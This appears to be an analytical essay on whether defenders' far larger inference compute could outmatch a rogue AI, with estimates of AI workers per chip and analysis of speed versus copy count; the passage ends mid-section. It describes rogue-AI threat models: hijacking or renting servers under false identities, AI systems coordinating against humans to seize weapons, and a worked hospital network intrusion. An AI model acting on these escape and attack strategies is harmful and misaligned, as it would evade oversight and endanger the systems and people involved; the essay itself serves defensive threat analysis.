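# Inference compute as AI labor in a contest between defenders and a rogue AI

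## The claim that defenders can outnumber a rogue AI

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers that any big enough set of chips can load and run. Running a model is called inference, while training is the process that produces the file. One file can run in many places at once, and each running instance is a model copy. A copy reads and writes tokens, which are units of text roughly three quarters of an English word long. If it has access to a computer, it can write programs, issue commands and read the results. An AI worker is a copy working on a task, regardless of how much it gets done compared with a human employee.

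Copying an AI model costs almost nothing, so the number of AI workers anyone can run depends mainly on inference compute, the computing power available for running models. A rogue AI, meaning an AI system that pursues its own ends outside the control of its developer or any lawful operator, would need chips to run on. Defenders, meaning the companies, agencies and software maintainers that lawfully protect computer systems, would also need chips for their AI systems, and they appear to have access to far more of them. It is unclear whether this makes up for an intruder's advantages.

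### The work of defence

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in software or its configuration that an attacker can use. An exploit is the code or series of steps that uses the flaw, for instance to take control of a machine. A patch is a change to the software that removes the flaw. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about, so no patch exists. The attack surface of a system is all the points at which somebody could attack it, so it grows with every program that accepts data from outside and every employee with a password.

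Defensive work comes in four main kinds. Finding flaws means reading code, or feeding a program strange inputs until it misbehaves. Fixing them means writing a patch, checking that it breaks nothing else, and installing it on the machines that still run the old version. Monitoring means watching computers and networks for signs of an intruder. Investigating starts once something looks wrong, and means working out how the intruder got in, what it touched and whether it is still there.

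Much of this work is easy to divide. Ten thousand workers can read ten thousand programs at the same time, which is why a large headcount is appealing.

### The argument in its strongest form

AI hardware is usually measured in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google alone at about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total, and all Chinese companies together at just over 5%. The unit is crude because it is based on a chip's top rated speed at one kind of arithmetic, but the gap between the five firms and everyone else is too wide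 for that to matter much.

A rogue AI owns no computing hardware, so it would have to rent chips under a false identity, break into servers, or keep running unnoticed on its developer's machines.

Windows on Theory's *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), an essay by the computer scientist Boaz Barak, makes the boldest case for relying on defenders to have more compute than a rogue AI. Barak warns that he left out hedges on purpose. He argues that the damage a hostile agent can do depends on its power relative to everyone else's. He suggests that North Korea, now a poor pariah state, might have ruled the world two hundred years ago with its present weapons. He then measures intelligence, to a first approximation, in units of compute, and sorts compute by whether it is used for attack, defence, or neutral profit-making business. In his account, order holds today because the resources that go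 into policing and defence exceed what criminals, terrorists and rogue states can muster. Smarter machines multiply what each side gets from its resources. Barak concedes that they may not multiply both sides' resources equally, which could change how large a lead the defenders need. But he argues that the multiplier is finite, so a large enough lead should preserve something like the present balance, even against a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human.

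Barak also thinks that very large attacks may require disproportionately more resources from the attacker, and that detection helps defenders. An attacker who wants to stay unseen has to evade detection on every query, while getting a forbidden answer out of a model takes only one success.

Defenders face constraints that a rogue AI does not. Barten and Martin (2025), in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, point out that a defensive AI answers to people and firms bound by law. It cannot spread across other people's servers or hire helpers with stolen money, and it may need an owner's approval before it acts against that owner's AI system. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists defenders' heavier bureaucracy and need for reliability among the attacker's advantages. A hospital's security team, for example, has to install patches without crashing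 the patient records. But the same paper lists defenders' greater numbers as an advantage for defence, and Barten and Martin note that a defensive AI may have lawful access to money, staff and the cooperation of the authorities.

The strongest version of the claim is that defenders' greater numbers make up for the work they lose by following rules. If working lawfully made each defensive worker five times less effective, defenders with a hundred times as many workers as the rogue AI would still do twenty times as much work. This assumes that the rules only reduce each worker's output. Some rules seem to limit how fast the work can go regardless of the number of workers. For example, a two-day approval takes just as long however many workers are waiting for it.

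Owning chips also doesn't mean using them for defence. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five AI developers with the most compute probably had access to less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025. Part of the rest runs recommender systems, which choose the posts and advertisements that people see. In Barak's scheme this compute is neutral. It doesn't protect anyone until someone reassigns it, which is presumably why he wants a fixed and sufficiently high fraction of compute to go to safety research, monitoring and mitigation at all times. Ownership statistics would also count a rogue AI's compute as Google's if it ran on a hijacked account in a Google data centre.

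### The same sum as a reason for alarm

Estimates of how many AI copies could be run were first used to support the opposite concern, that AI could overpower humanity. *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Holden Karnofsky, 2022) argues that systems no cleverer than people could do this through numbers and resources alone. It supposes that the first system able to do a remote worker's job would arrive around 2036. Using rough figures adapted from a report by Ajeya Cotra, it assumes that training the system would take 10^30 operations and running one copy would take 10^14 operations per second. Dividing the first by the second gives 10^16 seconds of running time, or about 300 million years. The computing power used for training could therefore run several hundred million copies for a year each, which Karnofsky compares to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. These figures are assumptions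 about a future system, so present models need a separate estimate.

Karnofsky considers the objection that no single actor could bring down civilisation because many companies and governments would have AI. He replies that this would not help if the AI systems were willing to coordinate with each other against people, because the outcome would then depend on the total number and resources of AIs compared with those of humans. He writes that AI systems might seize control of human weapons if they greatly outnumbered the humans working on cybersecurity and could coordinate with the AIs supposedly helping those humans.

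Karnofsky and Barak count AI workers in much the same way but differ over which side the defenders' own copies should count towards. Numbers favour the defenders if those copies do what they ask, but if the copies side with the rogue AI, human security staff face all of them at once. Counting chips can't settle which will happen, and the problem is hardest when both sides run the same model, since whatever led one copy to turn on its operator may be present in the rest. Even loyal copies may go unused. *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (Byrnes, 2022) lists a lack of human trust in good AI systems among the reasons why they might fail to stop bad ones. The headcount argument therefore rests on two large assumptions, that the defenders' copies are loyal and that people are willing to use them.

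Karnofsky argues that holding AI back would not remove the danger either. If people confined human-level AI to a small part of the available hardware, the rest would be, in a phrase he quotes from Carl Shulman, "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". A single escaped system could break into servers, make a few copies of itself, earn money and rent more servers. Having most of the world's chips helps defenders only if they are already using them, or if the chips are at least well guarded.

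### The strategy-stealing assumption

Paul Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, gave the optimistic argument a more general form. The name comes from a proof in game theory that the second player in a symmetric game cannot have a guaranteed way to win if an extra move never hurts. If the second player had one, the first player could make any opening move and then follow the same strategy, and both would be certain to win, which is impossible. Christiano's assumption is that people with AI systems under their control could gain about as much influence as a rogue AI could from an equal share of the world's resources. Influence would then be roughly proportional to resources, so a rogue AI with 1% of the resources would end up with something like 1% of the influence over the future. Christiano describes several ways in which the assumption could fail.

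The most important objection for security is that attack and defence are different tasks. A plan to release a lethal pandemic is of little use to someone trying to prevent one. If a rogue AI's best plan is a single surprise strike, the matching plan for people is to strike first, which requires knowing that the rogue AI exists and where it runs. Share of influence is also a poor measure of disaster, because most people could live with a rogue AI that had 1% of the influence over the future, but not if that 1% were enough to bring down the power grid.

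Equal resources can also produce unequal results when one side has more to lose. Suppose that if the defenders fight on, they have a 60% chance of complete victory and a 40% chance that everyone loses everything, while if they give in to a demand, they lose 30% of what they value. Giving in leaves them with 70% of what they value and fighting leaves them with an expected 60%, so they give in. A rogue AI that put no value on a compromise would fight on at the same odds.

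Some asymmetries favour the defender, however. The team behind seL4, a small operating-system core, used mathematical proof to rule out large classes of attack on it, and no exploit gives attackers an equivalent guarantee. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) used simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks through undiscovered flaws. In both, growing investment in a conflict favours attack while investment is low and defence once it is high enough. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) explains the result for software by noting that an attacker can use any flaw the defender has missed, but a fixed system contains a limited number of flaws, so a thorough enough search would find them all.

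If that is right, the outcome depends on more than the ratio between the two sides. A hundred workers against one is the same ratio as a hundred thousand against a thousand, but the larger contest might go better for the defenders. This argument depends heavily on the software staying unchanged, though, and real software changes all the time and gains new flaws as it does.

### A running example and three links

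Suppose the defenders commit 100,000 H100-equivalents of inference compute and the rogue AI runs on 1,000. If both run the same model in the same way, each chip supports the same number of workers on either side, so the headcount ratio R (the defenders' workers divided by the rogue AI's) is 100,000 ÷ 1,000 = 100.

The figures are illustrative, but neither is far-fetched. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI alone was using about 1.74 million H100-equivalents in December 2025. The defenders in the example have set aside about 6% of that amount. The rogue AI's 1,000 H100-equivalents are about one in 16,000 of the roughly 16 million that were operating worldwide, according to Epoch AI. A quantity that small could easily escape notice. Epoch AI cites an estimate by Grunewald and Fist that more than 100,000 Nvidia chips reached China in 2024 in violation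 of American export controls.

Three links connect this lead in chips to safer computers, and each of them can break.

R is 100 only if both sides get the same number of workers from each chip. If the rogue AI ran a smaller model that needed a quarter of the compute per copy, R would fall to 25 with no change in either side's chips, though the rogue AI's workers might also be less able.

A hundred times as many workers get a hundred times as much done only if the job can be divided among them and they do not all produce the same results.

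The defenders' work also has to make systems safer. Defenders could fix 99 out of 100 flaws and still lose because of the one that remained. They can also leave a known weakness unfixed. Barak gives the example of MD5, an old method for checking that nobody has tampered with a file. Its weaknesses were known in 1996 and practical attacks appeared in 2004, but many systems were still using it in 2020.

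## How many AI workers a given amount of compute runs

In the running example, the defenders have a hundred times as many chips as the rogue AI. To convert chips into workers, researchers usually estimate how many tokens the chips can produce in a day, then divide by the number of tokens equivalent to one person's working day.

### From chips to tokens

The billions of numbers in a model's file are its parameters. To produce a token, a chip performs about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each parameter the model uses. Many large models use only some of their parameters for any one token, and these are the active parameters. Chips also spend much of their time waiting for data from memory, so they do useful arithmetic at only a fraction of their top speed. That fraction is the utilization. The calculation then has two steps:

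tokens per day = chips × operations per second per chip × 86,400 seconds × utilization ÷ operations per token

human-equivalent workers = tokens per day ÷ tokens per human workday

In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) estimated how many AI workers OpenAI could run with GPT-5. They estimated that OpenAI had about 480,000 H100-equivalents running models, or 44% of its total, while the rest did training and experiments. They assumed 8-bit arithmetic for the H100, which can then perform about 2 × 10^15 operations a second, so the 480,000 would perform about 8 × 10^25 a day at full speed. They assumed utilization between 5% and 30% and arrived at roughly 10^25 operations a day, about 12% of that maximum.

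OpenAI has not published GPT-5's size. Denain and colleagues guessed that it has 50 to 300 billion active parameters, which implies 100 to 600 billion operations per token and roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. They also estimated daily tokens from usage. ChatGPT was probably sending about 4 billion messages a day, which at 4,000 tokens each makes 16 trillion tokens. Adding 25% for outside developers' use of the model gives 20 trillion. Combining the two methods, they got a median estimate of 19 trillion tokens a day.

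As a sanity check, they cite Google, whose models reportedly processed 980 trillion tokens in July 2025, or a little over 30 trillion a day. This check is weaker than it looks because, as Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* points out, Google's published totals very likely include the tokens its models read as well as those they write, and reading a token takes much less compute.

### Why the yardsticks disagree

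The second step needs a figure for tokens per human workday, and nobody has a good one.

People think at around 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens over eight hours. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by 240,000 gives about 80 million workers. This treats every token GPT-5 produces as equal to a token of human thought.

METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, offers a way to test that. It compares models with skilled people on the same software tasks, such as debugging a program. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, or 800,000 to 8 million for a workday of such tasks. That gives 2.4 to 24 million workers. A person thinks about 30,000 tokens in an hour, so GPT-5 used 3 to 33 times as many on this work. On other work it can use fewer. For example, it can translate a text with far fewer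 tokens than a human translator would think. Denain and colleagues therefore combined the estimates based on thinking speed and METR's tasks. Their median is 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

An older method divides the compute by the processing power of a human brain, commonly estimated at about 10^15 operations a second, instead of counting tokens. By this method, OpenAI's 10^25 operations a day would support only about 100,000 workers. (The article describes this as roughly 500 times smaller than its own estimate of 7 million, but the ratio is about 70.) The brain-based figure is lower because a brain, at thinking speed, performs more than 100 trillion operations per token of thought, while GPT-5 needs well under one trillion. The method might be a fair guide to a future system that needed as much compute as a brain, but it is a poor guide to how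 much work existing models can do. Karnofsky's assumption of 10^14 operations a second per copy gives an intermediate figure of about 1.2 million copies on OpenAI's hardware.

For defensive work, the METR yardstick seems the most useful, because fixing a flaw is a software task. But it only covers tasks that the model can complete. Epoch AI says that OpenAI could not do the jobs of 7 million people, because models couldn't do many tasks however much compute they used. If no model can carry out some part of an investigation, the defenders have no AI workers for that part, even if they double their chips.

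### Workers per chip

Seven million workers on 480,000 H100-equivalents is about 15 per chip. In the running example, the defenders' 100,000 chips would do the work of about 1.5 million people and the rogue AI's 1,000 chips the work of 15,000. Other yardsticks change both numbers enormously:

| Yardstick | Human-equivalent workers per chip | Defenders | Rogue AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain operations | 0.2 | 20,000 | 200 |
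| METR tasks, highest token use | 5 | 500,000 | 5,000 |
| Median estimate | 15 | 1.5 million | 15,000 |
| METR tasks, lowest token use | 50 | 5 million | 50,000 |
| Human thinking speed | 170 | 17 million | 170,000 |

The defenders have a hundred times as many in every row.

These are human-equivalents, not running copies. The number of copies is the number of tokens produced each second divided by the number one copy writes each second. OpenAI's 19 trillion tokens a day is 220 million a second, so if each copy wrote 35 tokens a second, there would be about 6.3 million copies. This is close to 7 million only because of the speed chosen. An operator could run fewer, faster copies and get a broadly similar output.

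The same distinction explains why some published counts look so low. In *Compute Forecast*, written for the *AI 2027* scenario, Dean (2025) estimated how many copies a leading AI company could run in 2027. He based this on memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read data from memory, because it often limits how fast a model can write. He projected that in early 2027 the company would give 6% of its compute, or 400,000 H100-equivalents, to AI systems doing research, enough to run 300,000 copies of a very large model. By the end of the year, 1 million H100-equivalents would run 600,000 copies of a smaller model. Both projections are below one copy per H100-equivalent, but Dean expected the copies to run at around 20 times human thinking speed, so 300,000 of them would do as much thinking as 6 million people.

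*How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), a post on the researcher's personal blog 01.me, estimates how many AI workers the world's compute could run. It starts with the equivalent of about 6 million Nvidia H200 chips (H100s with more and faster memory) and assigns 60% of them to inference. At about 15 "digital employees" per eight-chip server, the total is 6.8 million. The post also gives estimates of about 8 million, based on what customers pay for AI, and 15.4 million, based on the electricity supply.

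The blog's calculation gives just under two workers per chip, compared with 15 in Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI. Part of the difference comes from chip output, which is about 190 tokens a second in the blog's calculation and about 460 in Epoch AI's. The rest comes from how many tokens a worker needs. The blog assumes 100 tokens a second, or 8.6 million a day, while the OpenAI median implies about 2.7 million a day. Neither figure is unreasonable, since the number of tokens needed varies tenfold across METR's tasks alone.

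### What changed in 2026

Denain and colleagues were describing the autumn of 2025. Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between research and inference that year. OpenAI was using 1.74 million H100-equivalents in December, so about 870,000 would have been running models. At 15 workers per chip, that is about 13 million AI workers.

The world's stock of AI chips has also grown quickly. Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. It puts the number in operation at 16 million, assuming a chip takes three months to install, or about 12 million if it takes six. Dean had forecast 18 million by then, so his chip numbers, at least, have held up well. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, and 72% of the AI compute supplied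 since 2022 has gone to the United States, compared with about 10% to China.

The H100-equivalent has become a worse unit for counting workers because it measures arithmetic, and an AI agent (a copy that carries out a long series of steps on a computer) depends at least as much on memory. According to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, the world's capacity to run agents grew by a factor of 4.6 between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew by a factor of 2.6. On those figures, a unit of rated arithmetic capacity could run about 1.8 times as many agents as a year earlier.

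Much of that came from Blackwell, the Nvidia generation after the H100's. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian trade-press article on the same research, describes a modelled agent that has 262,000 tokens of earlier material in memory and handles about 1,000 new ones per request. On that workload, one GB300, a late Blackwell chip, is calculated to do the work of eight H200s. When Epoch AI checked this with a real model, Kimi K3, the GB300 produced about half the predicted output.

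Evidence on tokens per task is thinner. *Is a compute crunch coming?* cites reports that some Apple engineers may spend up to $300 a day on AI, enough for about 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7 or 25 million from Kimi K2.6, a cheaper model that anyone can download. Meta's use of 60 trillion tokens in a month works out to roughly 1 million output tokens per employee per day. The Opus and Meta figures fall within the range of 800,000 to 8 million estimated from METR's tasks, which gives the estimate slight support. But employees used these tokens to help with a day's work, not to do all of it.

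Raw token counts can also overstate the number of workers. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* reports that on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, more than 85% of agents' tokens come from rereading earlier material. Dividing total tokens by the number of output tokens per worker would therefore overcount workers more than sixfold. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference*, an essay that uses a similar calculation to estimate electricity demand, says the number of tokens needed per unit of useful work is poorly measured, which still seems right.

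The cost per task has fallen much faster than the stock of AI chips has grown. In 2025, GPT-5 could do debugging that would take an engineer an hour for $1 to $10, compared with $50 to $100 for the engineer. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen 13-fold a year since 2023. If that rate held for debugging, the same job would cost between 8 and 77 cents a year later. The trend was measured on benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, so it may not hold for security work.

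Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, used shipments of the fast memory that limits AI chip production to forecast how many AI agents could run at once. Epoch AI gives the result as 33 to 171 million agents on the most capable models, or billions on efficient open models, once all the memory shipped through 2027 is in use.

### Why the ratio is firmer than the counts

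A defender who wanted to know how many workers 100,000 chips would provide could reasonably answer anything from 83,000 to 60 million human-equivalents, because Epoch AI's interval is that wide. The headcount ratio R is much less uncertain. The number of copies that either side runs is

copies = chips × operations per second per chip × utilization ÷ (operations per token × tokens per second per copy)

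Dividing the defenders' copies by the rogue AI's gives

R = (ratio of chips) × (ratio of utilization) ÷ (ratio of operations per token) ÷ (ratio of speed per copy)

where each ratio is the defenders' figure over the rogue AI's, and H100-equivalents already allow for differences in chips' rated speed. In the running example both sides run the same model in the same way, so every ratio except the first is 1. It doesn't matter that nobody outside OpenAI knows how big GPT-5 is. If it turned out to be three times larger than expected, both sides would have a third as many copies. Tokens per workday don't appear in R at all, and they also cancel when comparing the two sides' human-equivalent output, provided both do work of similar difficulty.

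This depends on knowing how many chips the rogue AI has, and it would have every reason to hide them. The closest real comparison is chip smuggling. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Smugglers have buyers, warehouses and data centres, so a rogue AI would probably obtain far fewer chips. Still, the high end of the estimate is more than five times the low end, even though researchers and governments were actively looking for the smuggled chips. If the rogue AI in the example really had 5,000 chips, R would be 20.

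### What breaks the cancellation

The other ratios will not all be 1 in practice.

Model size may matter most, and the earlier case in which a model that needs less compute cut R to 25 was fairly mild. In the forecast for 2027, switching from the most capable models to efficient open ones raises the number of agents from at most 171 million to billions, a more than tenfold increase. The rogue AI might use small models for routine work, such as scanning for old software, and save its best model for the difficult steps. Defenders can do the same.

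A difference in model quality can also be expressed as a difference in compute. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the best models anyone can download trail the best restricted models by six to seven months in cyber capability. Because the price of a given level of performance falls by a factor of 13 each year, a side that far behind pays about four times as much for the same performance. So if the rogue AI were a restricted frontier model and a hospital's defenders had only downloadable models, a hundredfold lead in chips might give the defenders only about a 25-fold advantage. The fourfold figure is a rough upper estimate, because some of the fall in price comes from better hardware, which the hospital could also rent.

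The number of tokens each side uses per task doesn't change R, but it does change how large an advantage in output R gives. If the defenders' tasks took 1 million tokens per hour of human work and the rogue AI's took 100,000 (the two ends of the METR range), the defenders would still have a hundred times as many copies but only ten times the human-equivalent output.

Utilization probably favours the defenders. Chips reach high output when many copies share them, because each time a chip loads the model's parameters from memory it can use them for every copy in the batch. Epoch AI calculated that a rack of 72 linked Blackwell chips running Kimi K2.6 keeps gaining output until it serves about 870 users at once. The parameters alone take up 500 gigabytes, and an H100 holds less than 100, so even one copy needs at least six H100s with a fast connection between them. A thousand chips in one data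 centre could easily meet this requirement, but a rogue AI with a thousand chips scattered in ones and twos across hijacked servers would have to use a smaller model or accept very low speeds. If the defenders' utilization were 30% and the rogue AI's 5%, the two ends of the range that Denain and colleagues assumed, R would be 600. If defenders instead kept most of their chips idle for emergencies and the rogue AI kept all of its own busy, the same sixfold difference would cut R to 17.

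The type of chip has a similar effect. Blackwell chips made up half of the world's 8-bit arithmetic in mid-2026 but about 73% of its capacity for running agents, so they ran about 2.7 times as many agents per H100-equivalent as other chips. If the defenders had only Blackwell chips and the rogue AI only older ones, R would be about 270.

Memory for long contexts could move R further than any of these. Each copy of a model stores intermediate results, called the KV cache, for every token in its context, which is all the text it is working with at one time. The longer the contexts, the fewer copies fit in memory. In one of Dean's examples, a future server can hold 440 copies with an average of 20,000 tokens each. At 200,000 tokens each, the same memory would hold 44. *Is a compute crunch coming?* estimates that the world's Blackwell chips at the end of 2025, running Kimi K2.6, could have produced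 20 billion tokens a second on requests of about 8,000 tokens, but only 500 million on requests of 128,000.

That is a fortyfold difference. If the defenders had to read long logs while the rogue AI worked in short bursts, a 100-to-1 lead in chips could in principle shrink to a 2.5-to-1 lead in output. A gap that wide between the two sides is unlikely, since an intruder exploring an unfamiliar network also has a lot to remember. But the difference suggests that some of the defenders' copies will need much more compute than others, and that 15 workers per chip is too high an estimate for work that involves a lot of reading.

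All of this assumes that the 100,000 chips are working on defence. Dean expected a leading AI company to use about 2% of its compute for monitoring in 2025 and 2026, based on a rule of thumb in which a model a tenth as expensive to run as the main ones checks half of everything they read and write. For OpenAI at the end of 2025, 2% would be about 35,000 H100-equivalents, which would be used to monitor OpenAI's own models rather than to defend outside organisations such as hospitals. Getting more chips for defence may be hard because paying customers want them too. Epoch AI estimates that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to supply them is growing 3.4-fold.

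These adjustments multiply. If the defenders had 35,000 chips and the rogue AI still had 1,000, R would be 35. If the rogue AI's model also needed a quarter as much compute to run, R would be about 9.

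## Buying speed instead of more workers

The rogue AI in the running example can't run as many copies as the defenders. But anyone who runs a model can choose between many slow copies and fewer fast ones, and in some contests the side that finishes first wins.

### Why sharing chips slows each copy

A model handles a request in two stages. First it reads the input, such as a log file. The whole input is available at the start, so the chips can process thousands of tokens in parallel, and arithmetic speed limits how fast this stage runs. Then the model writes its answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. For every new token, the chips load the model's parameters from memory again, which for a single copy takes far longer than the arithmetic.

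Batching spreads that cost over all the copies that share the chips. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, starts with the simplest case, a model on one chip:

time per token = the larger of (parameter bytes ÷ memory bandwidth) and (2 × parameters × copies ÷ operations per second)

A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 70 gigabytes. An H100 can read about 3.3 terabytes a second from its memory, so reading all the weights takes 21 milliseconds. A copy running alone has to do this for every token, which limits it to 47 tokens a second. The arithmetic for each token takes only 0.07 milliseconds, so in principle about 300 copies could share the chip and each still write 47 tokens a second. Adding another 300 would halve each copy's speed without increasing total output.

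Real copies slow down sooner. For every token the chips must also read each copy's KV cache, and chips that work together exchange more data when the batch is larger. Epoch AI worked this out for Kimi K2.6 on a rack of 72 Blackwell chips, with about 8,500 tokens of context per copy. On perfect hardware, each token would take 0.87 milliseconds for the parameters plus 0.0005 milliseconds for each copy's context. Comparing its predictions with 111 real test runs, Epoch AI found that memory reached about 30% of its rated bandwidth and arithmetic 65% of its rated speed, and that every token took another 5 milliseconds regardless of batch size. Putting these corrections into the calculation gives roughly:

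| Copies sharing the rack | Tokens per second, each copy | Tokens per second, whole rack |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 124 | 12,400 |
| 1,000 | 105 | 105,000 |
| 10,000 | 36 | 356,000 |

Epoch AI's figure of 870 users, beyond which output stops rising, is for perfect hardware. Cutting the batch from 10,000 copies to 1,000 makes each copy three times as fast but reduces the rack's total output by 70%. Cutting it again to 100 makes each copy only 18% faster and reduces the remaining output by almost 90%.

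Dean forecast a similar trade-off for 2027. A thousand of the servers he expected could run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second each, or 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second each. The second setup is 30 times as fast but produces 7% as many tokens in total. The estimate for the second setup assumes that connections between the servers cause no delay.

### Why more chips stop helping

An operator can also split one model over several chips, so that each moves only part of the parameters. The chips then have to combine their partial results about four times in each of the model's layers. Llama 3 70B, an openly available model, has 80 layers, so every token needs 320 exchanges, one after another, and each exchange takes longer when more chips take part. Erdil approximates the result as

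time per token = parameter bytes ÷ (chips × bandwidth) + layers × 4 × 2 microseconds × (√chips − 1)

Adding chips shrinks the first term and enlarges the second. For Llama 3 70B at two bytes per parameter, the formula gives a maximum speed of 234 tokens a second, reached with 26 chips. It gives about 155 for 8 chips and 159 for 104, so quadrupling the number of chips from 26 would make the model slower.

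That formula assumes the chips pass data around a ring, which works badly for large groups. Erdil's fuller model allows for better arrangements and puts the best number of chips at 24 for a compressed version of the same model. It also includes speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them in a single pass. Even so, the maximum speed on H100s is 189 tokens a second for Llama 3 70B, 122 for the larger Llama 3.1 405B and 215 for DeepSeek-V3. These maximums are for one request at a time, regardless of cost. At a setting a business might choose, 247 copies of DeepSeek-V3 share 54 chips and each still gets 116 tokens a second, more than half the maximum.

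Maximum speed rises slowly as chips improve. Doubling memory bandwidth cuts the time per token by 20% or less, because the delay in passing data between chips remains. Using a smaller model helps more. As a rule of thumb, speed is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of parameters, so a model with a quarter of the parameters runs about twice as fast.

### What speed costs

AI companies now sell speed as an option. When Anthropic introduced a fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it charged six times the normal price for 2.5 times the speed (Willison 2026, *Claude*). The price of fast mode has since fallen to twice the standard rate. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists $80 per million output tokens in fast mode and $40 in standard mode. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* lists $40, compared with the standard $20 in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol*.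 Both fast modes offer up to 2.5 times the speed, though OpenAI guarantees a more modest rate of over 80 tokens a second 99% of the time.

These modes mainly speed up writing. Anthropic's *Fast mode* says the benefit is in output speed, not the wait for the first token, so a worker that reads long logs and writes short notes gains less.

Specialised chips give much larger speedups. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens a second, up to 14 times the standard speed, on Cerebras chips, each of which takes up a whole silicon wafer. According to Dean, the current Cerebras chip has nearly 6,000 times the memory bandwidth of an H100, but it holds only 44 gigabytes and costs $2–3 million. A model the size of Kimi K2.6 would need at least 12 of them, costing $24–36 million. At Dean's prices, that would buy 600 to 900 H100s. OpenAI has opened Ultrafast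 to a small group of customers and plans to expand access as capacity grows, but it has not announced a price.

Ordinary fast mode is therefore the easier case to cost. If 750 tokens a second is 14 times the standard speed, the standard speed is about 54, close to the 52.8 that *Claude Debuts Another Opus* lists for Claude Opus 5. Leaving aside what it reads, a standard copy of GPT-5.6 Sol that writes continuously costs about $3.90 an hour. A fast copy at 135 tokens a second costs about $19.40, because it writes 2.5 times as many tokens at twice the price. A budget of $1,950 an hour would pay for:

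| | Copies | Tokens per second, each copy | Total tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 500 | 54 | 27,000 |
| Fast | 100 | 135 | 13,500 |

The fast option provides one-fifth as many workers and half the output, but finishes any chain of steps in 40% of the time. At February's sixfold premium, the same choice would have left only one of every 15 workers.

### When being first matters

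An intruder who takes over one machine usually has to move to others before reaching anything valuable. Security companies call the time this takes "breakout time". CrowdStrike (2026) put the average for criminal intrusions at 29 minutes in 2025 and the fastest at 27 seconds. *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* (Salivio, 2026) describes an intrusion in which data theft began within four minutes of the first access.

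These times leave a single defensive copy room for very different amounts of work:

| Time available | Tokens at 54 per second | Tokens at 135 per second | Tokens at 750 per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 seconds | 1,500 | 3,600 | 20,000 |
| 4 minutes | 13,000 | 32,000 | 180,000 |
| 29 minutes | 94,000 | 235,000 | 1.3 million |

GPT-5 needed 100,000 to 1 million tokens for software tasks that take a person an hour. In 29 minutes, a standard copy could not quite finish even a 100,000-token task, while an Ultrafast copy could finish between one and 13 tasks, depending on how many tokens each needed. This comparison overstates the fast copy's advantage, because searching a disk or restarting a server takes just as long whichever copy gives the command.

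A second race begins when a software maker discloses a flaw. Anyone can compare the patched program with the old one, see what changed and start writing an exploit for machines that still run the old version. Suppose this takes 2 million tokens of trial and error, with each attempt building on the last. A standard copy would need about 10 hours, a fast one four hours, and an Ultrafast one 44 minutes. The value of the extra speed depends on how soon defenders install the patch. If most machines stay unpatched for a week, even the standard copy finishes in time, but if automatic updates reach them within two hours, only the Ultrafast copy does.

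A network break-in is the clearest case of a hundred slower workers losing to one fast one. Suppose a rogue AI has broken into a hospital's network and needs 60,000 tokens to work its way from the first machine to the account that controls the rest, and the defenders need the same number to follow its trail and lock the account. The rogue AI can't plan its steps in advance, because what it finds on one machine determines where it can go next. One copy running at 750 tokens a second takes 80 seconds. The defenders' hundred copies, at 54 tokens a second each, together write seven times as many tokens per second, but only one can usefully follow the trail at a time, so they take 18.5 minutes. Even if they notice the break-in immediately, they finish 17 minutes after the rogue AI.

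The defenders' hundred copies have the advantage when the work can be divided among them. Suppose that one of 1,000 programs contains a serious flaw, that checking a program takes 10,000 tokens, and that any copy that checks the flawed program will find the flaw. The hundred copies can check all the programs in 31 minutes. The rogue AI's single fast copy would need 3.7 hours, and would have checked about 139 programs after 31 minutes. If both sides check the programs in random order, the rogue AI finds the flaw first only about 7% of the time.

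In both cases the fast copy is 14 times as fast as each slow one. The outcomes differ because more of one job can be done in parallel than of the other, and most real jobs fall between the two.

### The smaller side's choice and the reply

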